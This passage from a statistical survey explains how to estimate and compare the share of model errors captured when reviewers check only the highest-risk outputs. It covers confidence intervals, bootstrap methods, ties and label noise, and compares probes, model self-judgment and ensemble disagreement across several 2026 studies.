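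The moving cutoff can therefore either increase or reduce the uncertainty in capture. For the normally distributed scores in the earlier three-column example, the bracket is about 0.98 when 1% of outputs are wrong and 0.49 when 20% are. At 20%, the standard error is 30% smaller than the simple formula gives. But if 1% of outputs are wrong, a 10% budget captures half of the errors, and one in five of the outputs at the cutoff is wrong, the bracket is 2.04 and the standard error is 43% larger than the simple formula gives. A curve that is still climbing steeply at the budget is a sign that the standard error may be larger.

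The correction hardly matters for the ten errors in 2,000 cases, because the bracket is 0.99 if about 1% of the cases near the cutoff are wrong.

### One budget or the whole curve

A pointwise 95% interval applies to a single budget. If someone draws one at each of 25 budgets and shades the region between the limits, the chance that the entire true curve lies inside that region is lower than 95%, even though the shading looks like a 95% guarantee for the whole curve. This matters whenever someone searches the curve for the budget with the most impressive result.

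A 95% confidence band contains the true curve at all the chosen budgets at once in 95% of samples. The simplest way to build one is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% failure rate among the budgets. With 25 budgets, each interval extends 3.09 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Every error in the top 5% is also in the top 10%, so captures at different budgets are closely related and the band is wider than necessary.

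Ash and Hughes-Oliver recommend a sup-t band, which accounts for these relations. The analyst estimates how captures at all the budgets vary together, simulates many curves with that pattern, and records each curve's largest deviation in standard errors. The 95th percentile of those deviations replaces 1.96. They also add two captured and two missed errors before computing the band, for the same reason that the Wilson interval shifts towards 50%. In simulations with 150,000 compounds, 0.2% of them active, this version gave the best balance of reliability and width.

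They advise analysts to choose a few budgets in advance if they can, and to use pointwise intervals at those budgets. A band is for analysts who have not chosen a budget in advance or who want to make claims about the whole curve.

### Two rankings of the same cases

Two scores usually rank the same test set, so only the errors that one score places in the queue and the other misses help show which score is better. McNemar's test, a standard comparison of paired yes-or-no outcomes, is based on this idea.

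If there are ten errors and one score captures seven while the other captures five of those same seven, the scores differ on only two errors. Two equally good scores that differed on two errors would produce a split this uneven half the time. An exact version of the test needs at least six differing errors to reach the usual 5% threshold, even when all of them favour the same score.

Ash and Hughes-Oliver show how much the pairing matters, using their set of 85 active compounds. They compared Surflex-dock, a program that scores how well a compound fits a protein, with a consensus score that combines Surflex-dock with a second program, ICM. In the top 10% of the list, the consensus found five more active compounds, a gain of 5.9 percentage points. Treating the two rankings as independent gave a standard error of 6.1 points and a p-value of 0.33. (The p-value is the probability of a difference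 at least this large if the rankings were equally good.) Their own method, EmProc, which accounts for the moving cutoffs and the overlap between rankings, gave a standard error of 2.5 points and a p-value of 0.02.

That result is still fragile. Ash and Hughes-Oliver's figures for McNemar's test imply that only five active compounds were found by one queue and missed by the other, and the consensus found all five. An exact test on five out of five gives a p-value of 0.06. The EmProc p-value also rose to 0.06 when they adjusted for having made nine comparisons. The 31-point gap between the consensus and ICM remained significant by every method. They concluded that the data could not support any comparison at a budget of 0.1%, which meant testing three compounds.

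The paired bootstrap makes the same kind of comparison by resampling. An analyst draws cases from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The analyst then ranks the new set by each score, reapplies the budget, and records the difference in capture. After a few thousand rounds, the interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded differences. It's important to reapply the budget each round, because otherwise the cutoff would not move as it does in real samples.

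Gulati and Wunder draw errors and correct answers separately in each of 2,000 rounds, so every round has the same number of errors. One of their test sets contained 107 wrong answers. At a 5% budget, the score from the model's internal activity captured 40.2% of them, compared with 30.8% for the score from its stated judgment. The paired interval for the gain, converted from the residual error rates they report, runs from about 2 to 18 points and excludes zero. Separate Wilson intervals would overlap, running from about 31% to 50% and from 23% to 40%, so a reader who had only those might miss the difference.

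Bootstrap resamples can't contain errors that the original sample lacks. If all ten errors fall well inside the reviewed part of the queue, nearly every resample will also show 100% capture, and the interval will be far too narrow. For a single proportion, Anglin suggests adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling, which brought coverage back to about 95% in simulations. Gulati and Wunder use Wilson intervals for single capture rates and the bootstrap for differences. They keep the fitted scores fixed throughout, so their intervals omit the variation that retraining would add.

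### Cases that share a source

The usual standard error assumes that cases are independent, but test cases often come in families, such as several questions about one document or several clips from one video. If a score misses one error in a difficult document, it will probably miss others there. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes two extremes. If results within a family are unrelated, that standard error is right, and if they are identical, each family counts as a single observation.

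Anglin uses an approximation from survey research for the cases in between. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the average number of observations per source and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between sources. For capture, the observations are errors. Take 90 errors and a ρ of 0.1. If they come from 30 sources with three errors each, the factor is 1.2 and they are worth about 75 independent errors. If they come from three sources with 30 each, the factor is 3.9 and they are worth about 23.

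The bootstrap can account for this if the analyst draws whole sources instead of single cases. A cluster bootstrap keeps every case from each source drawn, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the cases within each source. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, the cluster bootstrap's intervals included the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap's 94.7%, both with the invented success and failure added. With only about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap was good enough, and the hierarchical one gave wider intervals than necessary.

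*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to a test with several wordings of each question, by resampling whole questions rather than single wordings. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correcting for this would make an interval 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

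### When the budget cuts through a tie

Many error-risk scores take only a few values, so the review cutoff often falls within a group of cases with the same score. Which of these cases get reviewed, and therefore the capture figure, then depends on their order in the file. If the file happens to list errors first, the score will look better than it is.

Gulati and Wunder avoid this by reporting the capture that random selection within the tied group would give on average:

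1. Take all the cases that score above the tied group and count the errors among them.
2. Work out how many places remain in the budget.
3. Multiply the remaining places by the error rate within the tied group.
4. Add this to the count from step 1 and divide by the total number of errors.

Suppose there are 10,000 cases with 100 errors, and a team can review 500 cases. The 420 cases ranked above the tie contain 30 errors, and the 200 tied cases contain 10. Filling the remaining 80 places at random from the tied cases adds 80 × 10/200 = 4 errors on average, so expected capture is 34%. A program that ignored the tie could report anything from 30% to 40%, depending on the order of the file. A real team draws only once, and its result would typically differ from the average by one or two errors.

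Ash and Hughes-Oliver instead leave out the whole tied group, so capture in this example would be 30%, with 420 cases reviewed rather than 500. This also prevents a lucky file order from inflating the result, but enrichment would be too low if calculated with the full budget of 500.

How much ties matter depends on the score. In Gulati and Wunder's data, the tied group at the cutoff for a 5% budget never had more than two answers, even though between 68% and 96% of the model's stated probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Many of these values repeated exactly, but no tied group had more than 173 answers.

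The ties are much larger in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies how language models compare two responses on several criteria when the weights are not specified. One part of the study replaces the language model with a fixed rule. The data come from HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared two AI responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The rule weights the four criteria equally and picks whichever response comes out ahead. It produced 26,710 verdicts, and the researchers asked which verdicts people should review.

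They count errors in two ways. A directional error is a verdict for one response when the person preferred the other, and there were 487 of these, or 1.8%. The "tie-aware" count also includes verdicts for a winner where the person had called the comparison a draw, which brings the total to 2,035, or 7.6%. (The name refers to draws in the human judgments and has nothing to do with tied scores.)

The table gives expected capture, as a percentage, for six ways of ordering the verdicts. In a conflict, at least one criterion favours each response. In a two-to-one conflict, two criteria favour one response, one favours the other and one is tied. Pan and colleagues fitted the last two orderings in each half of the table to 18,674 earlier verdicts.

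| Verdicts reviewed first | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8.32% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directional errors (487)** | | | | | | | |
| Smallest lead for the winner | 3.21 | 6.41 | 16.03 | 26.68 | 32.07 | 48.10 | 64.14 |
| Any conflict | 5.36 | 10.71 | 26.79 | 44.58 | 53.59 | 61.50 | 63.76 |
| Two-to-one conflict | 6.49 | 12.98 | 32.45 | 54.00 | 54.85 | 57.36 | 59.86 |
| Any conflict, then smallest lead | 6.49 | 12.98 | 32.45 | 54.00 | 57.42 | 66.01 | 74.15 |
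| Past error rate of the rating pattern | 13.70 | 25.76 | 38.46 | 53.21 | 59.32 | 69.67 | 75.46 |
| Logistic regression | 13.12 | 27.13 | 42.87 | 53.80 | 59.77 | 70.93 | 76.33 |
| **Tie-aware errors (2,035)** | | | | | | | |
| Smallest lead for the winner | 2.78 | 5.57 | 13.92 | 23.18 | 27.86 | 41.78 | 55.72 |
| Any conflict | 2.40 | 4.79 | 11.98 | 19.95 | 23.98 | 29.91 | 34.03 |
| Two-to-one conflict | 2.85 | 5.70 | 14.26 | 23.73 | 25.13 | 29.29 | 33.45 |
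| Any conflict, then smallest lead | 2.85 | 5.70 | 14.26 | 23.73 | 25.51 | 37.33 | 51.10 |
| Past error rate of the rating pattern | 4.50 | 8.45 | 20.41 | 32.21 | 36.99 | 50.68 | 62.71 |
| Logistic regression | 3.79 | 7.84 | 20.22 | 32.46 | 37.30 | 50.11 | 61.30 |

The two-to-one ordering scores each verdict only yes or no. There were 2,222 two-to-one conflicts, 8.32% of all verdicts, and they contained 263 of the 487 directional errors. Up to a review budget of 8.32%, the queue is a random selection from these conflicts, so capture rises in a straight line and enrichment stays at 6.5. The first four figures in that row are one measurement and three fractions of it, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as separate confirmations. Beyond 8.32%, the queue fills at random from the other 24,488 verdicts, and capture rises much more slowly.

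The fitted orderings also have ties because they use only the ratings on four criteria, each of which favours one response, the other or neither. Only 62 patterns of ratings lead to a verdict, so even logistic regression can give at most 62 different scores to 26,710 verdicts.

At the 8.32% budget, the two-to-one ordering captured 0.2 points more of the directional errors than logistic regression. The paired bootstrap interval, which Pan and colleagues widened to allow for 70 comparisons, runs from −2.4 to 1.7 points, so the data do not show which method captures more. For the tie-aware errors, logistic regression led by 8.7 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 12.2. These intervals may be too narrow, because the same person could contribute several comparisons to HUMAINE and the researchers could not resample by person without participant identifiers.

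### Groups with no errors

Analysts often calculate capture separately for each language, hospital or type of task and then average the results. When errors are rare, some groups will have none, and their capture is undefined. A group of 1,000 cases with a true error rate of 0.2% has no errors about 13% of the time. Analysts commonly leave such groups out of the average, as Bernardino and Aparicio do in their simulations.

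Leaving out groups with no errors changes what the average capture rate means. For example, in three groups of equal size, the queues might capture 25 of 50 errors in the first and the only error in the second, while the third has no errors. The average over the first two groups is 75%, although the queues captured 26 of 51 errors, or 51%, because the average gives the single error in the second group as much weight as all 50 in the first.

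If the developers then fixed that single error, the second group would also drop out, and average capture would fall from 75% to 50% even though the model had improved. Dropping groups can't distort a comparison between two scores on the same outputs, because both lose the same groups, but it can distort a comparison between two models or two versions of one model.

Adding up the errors across groups before dividing avoids the problem, but large groups then dominate the result. If each group matters individually, the clearest approach is to report the number of errors captured and the total number of errors for each group, including zeros. The residual error rate is also useful because it is defined even when a group has no errors.

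### Choosing the winner on the test set

Suppose a team tries 20 scores on the test set with ten errors and reports the best one. If every score has a true capture of 50% and the scores capture errors independently of one another, the best will capture 7.9 of the ten errors on average, so the team will report about 79%. With 500 errors, it would report about 54%. Real scores tend to capture the same errors, which makes the effect smaller, but choosing the best of many scores using few errors still tends to overstate its capture.

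A Wilson interval around the winner's 79% would not correct this, because it assumes the team chose the score beforehand. Adjusting for multiple comparisons helps in judging whether one score beats another. The software library *evalci* (2026) adjusts for every pair of models it compares, including those a user might not have reported. The adjustment changes the p-values but not the winner's inflated capture.

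The reliable solution is to choose the score on one set of labelled cases and measure it on another, but splitting a set with ten errors leaves only about five in each half. The alternative is to commit to one score before looking at the test results. Gulati and Wunder committed to a single configuration for all six of their model and dataset pairs. They also reported results for other settings, but state that those results do not justify picking the best setting afterwards.

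Choosing the budget after seeing the results has a similar effect. In the table above, 8.32% is the only budget at which the two-to-one ordering does as well as logistic regression on directional errors. It is 10.4 points behind at 5% and 4.9 points behind at 10%. A reader who saw only the 8.32% column would think the two orderings were equally good. Pan and colleagues set the 8.32% budget by the size of the two-to-one group, without looking at the errors, and they report all seven budgets.

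### Wrong labels and the wrong sample

Wrong labels can shift the estimate so much that its interval excludes the value correct labels would give. In the set with ten errors, suppose labellers wrongly mark ten of the 1,990 correct outputs as errors, a mistake rate of 0.5%. If those ten are scattered at random, about one will be in the top 10%. Measured capture then falls from 70% to 8 in 20, or 40%, with a Wilson interval from 22% to 61%. This interval is narrower than before, because the set now seems to contain more errors, but it excludes 70%. Automatic labelling can easily make such mistakes. For example, Gulati and Wunder's matching rule for one set of mathematics problems treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

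A curve can also be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative. Ash and Hughes-Oliver warn that a drug-screening benchmark will probably misjudge a program's performance in a real search unless the benchmark's compounds are a random sample of those in the search. Adding more compounds from the same biased source would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the right value.

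## Experiments that compare error-risk scores at the same review budget

Several studies published in 2026 compare error-risk scores on fully labelled test sets, changing only the ranking. They can show which of two scores sends reviewers more errors for the cases and review budget tested. Their results conflict on one popular kind of score, which flags a case for review when two or more predictions about it disagree.

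### A model's own judgment against its internal activity

Gulati and Wunder tested three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder mathematics problems from MATH. Each model solved a problem and then judged its own solution. One score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The other comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity during that judgment to predict whether the answer is right.

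To build the probe, they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that draws information from earlier parts of the text. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data, and trained a small neural network on them five times from different random starting points. The score is the average of the five outputs. The probe required roughly 7,000 labelled answers for each model and dataset, while the model's own judgment requires none. Only about 370 of Qwen2.5's training answers on GSM8K were wrong, so that probe had few errors to learn from.

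The table gives capture at a 5% budget, with the intervals again converted from residual error rates.

| Model and test set | Error rate | Capture, own judgment | Capture, probe | Gain in points (95% interval) | Ceiling | AUROC, judgment and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 22.5 (12.5 to 30.1) | 82.5% | 0.848, 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 9.3 (1.9 to 17.8) | 61.7% | 0.873, 0.858 |
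| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 10.7 (6.4 to 14.2) | 27.9% | 0.697, 0.813 |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 5.5 (4.1 to 7.1) | 27.2% | 0.822, 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 1.3 (0.5 to 2.3) | 18.5% | 0.848, 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.6) | 10.1% | 0.696, 0.865 |

The probe captured more errors in all six comparisons, and every interval excludes zero, although the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The gains were much smaller on MATH, where less improvement was possible. Llama 3.1 was wrong on almost half of the MATH problems, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most 10.1% of its errors. Almost every answer the probe selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of those selected by the model's own judgment. No score could have raised the share of errors caught by much more than two percentage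 points over that judgment.

For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, as mentioned earlier, the score with the slightly lower AUROC captured more errors. AUROC was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the model's own judgment, and the interval for the difference, from −0.048 to 0.017, includes zero. But the probe's queue of 66 answers contained 43 errors, while the queue from the model's own judgment contained 33. A team that chose by AUROC would probably have missed ten more errors. The model's own judgment must have separated errors from correct answers better than the probe did further down the list.

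The results at larger budgets fit that explanation. At 10%, the probe was ahead in all six comparisons, but only four of the intervals excluded zero. At 20%, its advantage on GSM8K had shrunk to almost nothing for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, and both intervals included zero. Llama 3.1's own judgment was much weaker on GSM8K, and the probe's advantage there grew with the budget. On MATH, the probe stayed ahead at every budget tested. So for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a probe is worth using only if reviewers have time for just a small fraction of the answers.

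A probe could do well by recognising what wrong answers look like, for example if they tend to be longer. Gulati and Wunder checked this with seven surface features, such as the number of words, digits and arithmetic symbols. A classifier using only these features reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, and for Llama 3.1 it scored higher than the model's own judgment on both datasets. Surface features therefore carry some of the signal, but removing everything in the internal activity that they could predict linearly lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.04.

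Gulati and Wunder also excluded from the test set answers that ran out of space before finishing, which removed 534 of Llama 3.1's 5,000 answers on MATH. Counting those as errors would raise its error rate from 49.4% to 54.8%. These answers might be easy to spot because the text stops mid-solution, but nobody knows how including them would change the gap between the two scores.

### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

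The comparison is a little unfair to the model's own judgment, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. *Confidently Wrong* addresses this by adding a third score, from a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only signals from the model's output, namely the model's judgment of its own answer and three measures of how probable its words were. The test used FinQA, a set of arithmetic questions about company filings, and three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters that were wrong on 30% to 40% of the questions.

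It also examined confident errors separately. The researcher asked each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. The table gives the percentage captured at a 20% review budget.

| Errors counted | Own judgment | Trained on output signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, Qwen3-8B | 37 | 38 | 45 |
| All, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| All, Gemma-2-9B | 32 | 38 | 44 |
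| Confident only, Qwen3-8B | 23 | 25 | 40 |
| Confident only, Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| Confident only, Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 22 | 33 |

For Qwen3 and Gemma-2, the probe captured 6 to 7 percentage points more of all errors than the classifier trained on output signals, with intervals that exclude zero. The labels alone can't explain its advantage there. For Llama-3.1, the two were level at review budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. That model was confident less often, so its outputs already revealed many of its errors.

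An overall capture figure can hide a low capture rate for confident errors. At a 20% review budget, ranking by Llama-3.1's own judgment captured 36% of all errors but only 7% of the confident ones, while random review would be expected to capture 20% of each. Confident errors are the hardest for anyone downstream to notice, because the model gives the same wrong answer when asked again.

### Disagreement inside an ensemble

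An ensemble is a group of models that each make a prediction about the same case, which the system then averages. It offers two natural error-risk scores. One is the uncertainty of the average. If the members give one of two classes a mean probability p̄, the entropy of that mean is

H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄),

which is highest when p̄ is 0.5. The other is how much the members disagree. Bernardino and Aparicio measure this by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the individual members. Turned round, this gives

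entropy of the mean = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Entropy therefore already includes disagreement, and the practical question is whether disagreement ranks errors better without the other part.

They tested this in a simulation. Each ensemble member's prediction, in log-odds, is the sum of a signal pointing to the right class, an ambiguity that all members share, and the member's own noise. In 40% of cases, which they call shifted, this noise is one to six times as large as in the rest. They combined five noise ratios with eight ensemble sizes, from 3 to 50 members, and simulated each of the 40 settings 200 times, with 15 groups of 1,006 cases each time. Average error rates ranged from 2.3% to 9.7%.

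At a 10% review budget, ranking by disagreement captured a smaller share of the errors than ranking by entropy in all 40 settings, with gaps of 13 to 65 percentage points.

Two invented cases show how this happens. In case A, all three members give a probability of 0.52, so disagreement is zero, but entropy is near its maximum of 0.69 because the average is close to 0.5. In case B, the members give 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, which average 0.88. Disagreement is about 0.08 and entropy is 0.37. Ranking by disagreement sends case B to review before case A, although all three members favour the same class in case B. Ranking by entropy sends case A first, and case A is about four times as likely to be an error if the probabilities are roughly calibrated.

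Disagreement does carry some information in this model. Large scatter among the members suggests a shifted case, in which the average is less reliable than it looks. But averaging cancels the members' own noise, and it cancels more of it as the ensemble grows. Bernardino and Aparicio prove a limit on what is left. For two cases whose average log-odds are equally far from the boundary between the classes, one shifted and one ordinary, the error probabilities differ by at most

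0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²)/(M × s²),

where M is the number of members, s is the standard deviation of the shared ambiguity, and τ₁ and τ₀ are those of the members' own noise in shifted and ordinary cases. With their main settings and a noise ratio of 3, the limit is 22 percentage points for 3 members and 1.3 points for 50. A larger ensemble makes shifted cases easier to recognise, but recognising them says less about whether the answer is wrong.

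This probably also explains why the loss grew with ensemble size. At a noise ratio of 6, it rose from 13 points with 3 members to 57 points with 50. With 50 members, disagreement identifies the shifted cases very well and can fill a 10% queue with them, but the ensemble's average prediction is correct for most of them.

Using disagreement to refine entropy rather than replace it made little difference. A score fitted to both entropy and scatter gained little and did worse in several settings. Another score, derived from the model's mathematics, gained at most 3.7 points. Neither result sets a firm upper limit, because the theory classifies cases by average log-odds and the simulation classifies them by average probability. These can differ. For example, log-odds of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.64.

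The simulation's design favours entropy. Its members are equally accurate, and their individual noise is independent and normally distributed. If the noise is the same in all cases, the theory shows that entropy of the average log-odds is the best possible ranking for errors of the average log-odds classifier. Real ensembles can be badly calibrated, and all their members can share a mistaken belief, which would make the average confidently wrong. The size of the loss also depends on the chosen numbers. With more shared ambiguity and more noise, it was between 12 and 21 points at a noise ratio of 3. Bernardino and Aparicio wrote with deepfake detection in mind but didn't test a detector, so their result shows how the loss can arise but doesn't estimate its size in a newsroom.

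Real data provide some support. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) used data from 811 patients with two ultrasound images each. A classifier scored both images, and the average score determined whether the patient's finding was classified as benign or malignant. They then ranked these decisions by confidence in the average, with and without the gap between the two scores as an extra input.

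Their main classifier made 94 errors. Sending 80 patients to review captured 27 of them with either ranking, and sending 160 captured 51 without the gap and 52 with it. Nazarov and colleagues compared the rankings across all budgets, and the interval for the difference included zero. The results were similar partly because two probabilities that average 0.95 can't be more than 0.1 apart, so a confident average rules out a large disagreement. However, 94 errors are too few to rule out a small benefit.

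### Disagreement between two records of one case

*The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result with aviation safety reports. It used incident reports that pilots and others submitted voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts assign each report a primary problem, and the models had to predict whether the analyst had named the aircraft itself.

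Most cases have both the reporter's own narrative, with a median length of 178 words or other short units of text, and an analyst's synopsis, with a median of 19. The researchers trained one model on each type of record and tested them on about 17,800 cases. They then ranked the synopsis model's errors by its disagreement with the narrative model and, separately, by its own lack of confidence. The table gives average capture over three training runs, calculated from the figures in the supplement.

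| Budget | Disagreement first | Lowest confidence first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 5.4 |
| 10% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 6.6 |
| 11% | 44.1% | 38.4% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 |
| 30% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 4.6 |

Disagreement captured more errors than confidence at every review budget from 1% to 30%. At each budget in the table, even the worst training run for disagreement captured more errors than the best run for confidence. Enrichment at 5% was 5.0 for disagreement and 3.9 for confidence. At 30%, it was 2.6 and 2.5.

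The two models disagreed on 11.3% of cases. Because there were only two possible answers, exactly one model was wrong in each of these cases, and even the better model was right only slightly more often than chance. When the models agreed, they were right 93.1% of the time, which left both wrong on about 6% of all cases. Flagging disagreements misses all of these shared errors, which make up more than half of the synopsis model's errors.

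The figures would probably differ in practice. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the reports had the aircraft as their primary problem, which changes both the error rate and the amount of disagreement. The synopsis comes from the same process that assigns the label, and it doesn't exist until an analyst has handled the report. A ranking based on it could therefore help check the analysts' coding afterwards, but it couldn't be used to choose which reports they read first. Ihshaish and colleagues also planned this analysis after seeing other results and describe it as exploratory.

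The second opinion can also come from a different model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give one model's answer to another and measure how improbable its words are under the second model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. When Qwen2.5 7B scored answers from OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo-7B's own entropy was no better than chance at 0.50. Results were mixed on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where Llama 3 8B's own entropy reached 0.86 but the score from Qwen2.5 7B reached only 0.77. Gorbett and Jana don't report what share of errors each score captures at a fixed review budget, and the Qwen2.5 result on GSM8K shows that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee higher capture.

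### Why the results on disagreement conflict

The studies use the word "disagreement" for different things, and they compare it with different alternatives.

| Study | What disagrees | Whose errors the score ranks | Alternative score | Result for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardino and Aparicio | Members of a simulated ensemble | The average of all members | Entropy of that average | 13 to 65 points lower capture at 10% |
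| Nazarov and colleagues | Scores for two images of one patient | The average of both scores | Confidence in that average | No clear gain when added to confidence |
| Ihshaish and colleagues | Models reading two records of one case | The synopsis model alone | That model's own confidence | 5 to 7 points higher capture at 5% to 30% |
| Gorbett and Jana | One model's answer and a second model | The first model alone | The first model's own entropy | Higher average AUROC on MMLU, mixed on TriviaQA |

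The source of the disagreement may explain these results. Members of an ensemble receive the same input, so their differences may be mostly noise, while two records of an incident can contain different facts. This explanation is plausible for the aviation reports but doesn't fit the ultrasound study well, because two images of one patient are also different inputs, and the gap between their scores still added almost nothing.

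The choice of alternative fits all four results better. In the simulation and the ultrasound study, the alternative was confidence in an average that already included every prediction, so disagreement could add little. In the aviation study, the alternative was the confidence of a model that had no access to the narrative, so the disagreement score drew on a second document as well as a second opinion. Some of its advantage may come from that document.

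No study has separated the two explanations on the same cases. Researchers could do so with the aviation data by averaging the two models' predictions, keeping the resulting labels fixed, and comparing disagreement with the entropy of the average. If disagreement still captured more errors, the source of the disagreement would matter in its own right. If it captured fewer, teams with a second prediction would do better to average it with the first than to use it to flag cases for review.

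Scores that find different errors are still hard to combine. *B-CARE* (2026) ranks errors in stance detection, where a model decides whether a text supports or opposes something. It compared its own score with predictive entropy at a 20% review budget, across 12 combinations of dataset and model. The two scores found partly different errors, but averaging their ranks did not consistently improve the ranking. Adding up the errors in both queues would exaggerate the benefit, because two separate 20% queues can contain up to 40% of the cases. In a single 20% queue, each case added from one score's ranking displaces a case from the other's.

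*Confidently Wrong* addressed the same problem by reserving some places in the review queue for the answers that output signals rated least certain and filling the rest with the probe's choices. At a 20% budget, this captured between 0.4 and 1.8 points more errors than the probe alone, but all three intervals included zero.

### Moving a score to new data

All these comparisons hold for the population that the researchers labelled. Gulati and Wunder tested probes outside that population by training each one on one mathematics dataset and using it on the other. In all six tests, AUROC was between 0.040 and 0.270 lower than for a probe trained on the dataset being tested. In five of the six, the model's own judgment, which needed no training, did better than the transferred probe.

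Llama 3.1 had the largest loss. On MATH, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.865, but one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.595, below the 0.696 of the model's own judgment. Removing the surface features lowered the GSM8K-trained probe's AUROC to 0.448, slightly worse than random, even though the same kind of probe reached 0.853 when trained on MATH.

Besides changing the dataset to MATH, the researchers ran the models with less precise numerical weights and let them write answers twice as long, so the experiment can't show which change caused the loss. In *Confidently Wrong*, a probe moved between two sets of financial questions lost between 0.07 and 0.16 of AUROC and usually fell below the output signals. A different error rate alone would have left AUROC unchanged, so these probes had become worse at telling errors from correct answers. Both studies report the loss only as AUROC, so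 they don't show how many errors a transferred probe would miss at a 5% budget. A team that changes its model, questions or settings would have to label new cases to find out.

### What happens to the selected cases

No person reviewed the queues in these experiments, so none of them measured a benefit from human review. Gulati and Wunder tried an automatic remedy on GSM8K. The model solved each selected problem five more times, and the majority answer replaced the original. Applied to every problem, this would have corrected 120 of Llama 3.1's 229 errors and made 28 correct answers wrong. For Gemma 3, it would have corrected 19 of 77 errors and made seven correct answers wrong.

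When the budget allowed 10% of problems to be solved again, choosing them with the probe raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by 1.2 points more than choosing them by the model's own judgment, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.1. For Gemma 3, the two methods gave exactly the same accuracy. Yet the probe's largest lead in error capture was also for Gemma 3 on GSM8K, at 22.5 points with a 5% budget, measured on a separate set of answers to the same problems. Solving the problem again did not fix most of Gemma 3's errors, so finding more of them did not improve the final answers.

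## Estimating capture when only some cases have been checked

The experiments described so far had a label for every case. A team that uses a model in its daily work usually has labels only for the cases it reviewed, so it has to estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs. Reviewers check the 1,000 with the highest risk scores and find 60 errors, so precision is 6%. Capture is 60 divided by the total number of errors, which nobody knows. It could be anywhere from 0.7% (if the other 9,000 outputs are all wrong) to 100% (if they are all correct). Enrichment is just as uncertain, because it depends on the base error rate.

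More analysis of the 1,000 labels wouldn't help. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two sets of labels that agree on every reviewed case, where the second set counts every unreviewed case as an error. A method that uses only the reviewed labels gives the same answer for both sets, so to be right about the second, its answer must always allow for the possibility that all 9,000 unreviewed outputs are errors.

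Comparing several methods doesn't reveal the cases they all missed either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of screening decisions on which papers a literature review should include. The researchers confirmed 316 eligible papers, but they could confirm a paper only if at least one of four original workflows had selected it. Seven of the 316 appeared in just one of the nine sets, which suggests that all nine may have missed a few more. Recall measured against the 316 would then be too high.

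### A random audit of the remainder

The team can estimate the number of errors in the 9,000 unreviewed outputs by checking a random sample of them. Suppose it checks 300 and finds three errors. That is an error rate of 1%, or about 90 errors among the 9,000. Adding the 60 errors found in the queue gives a total of about 150, so estimated capture is 60/150, or 40%.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three errors. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.21% to 2.89%, or 19 to 260 errors among the 9,000 cases. Capture could therefore be as low as 60/320 (19%) or as high as 60/79 (76%). Random review would capture 10%, so the audit shows that the ranking is better than chance, but not whether the queue contains most of the errors or only about a fifth of them.

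The estimate also tends to be too high on average. If 90 errors remained and the team repeated the audit many times, the estimates would average about 45%, because a sample with too few errors raises the estimate by more than a sample with too many lowers it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives a case in which true recall is 25% but the average estimate is 31%, using samples of 100 documents from each of the retrieved and unretrieved parts of a collection.

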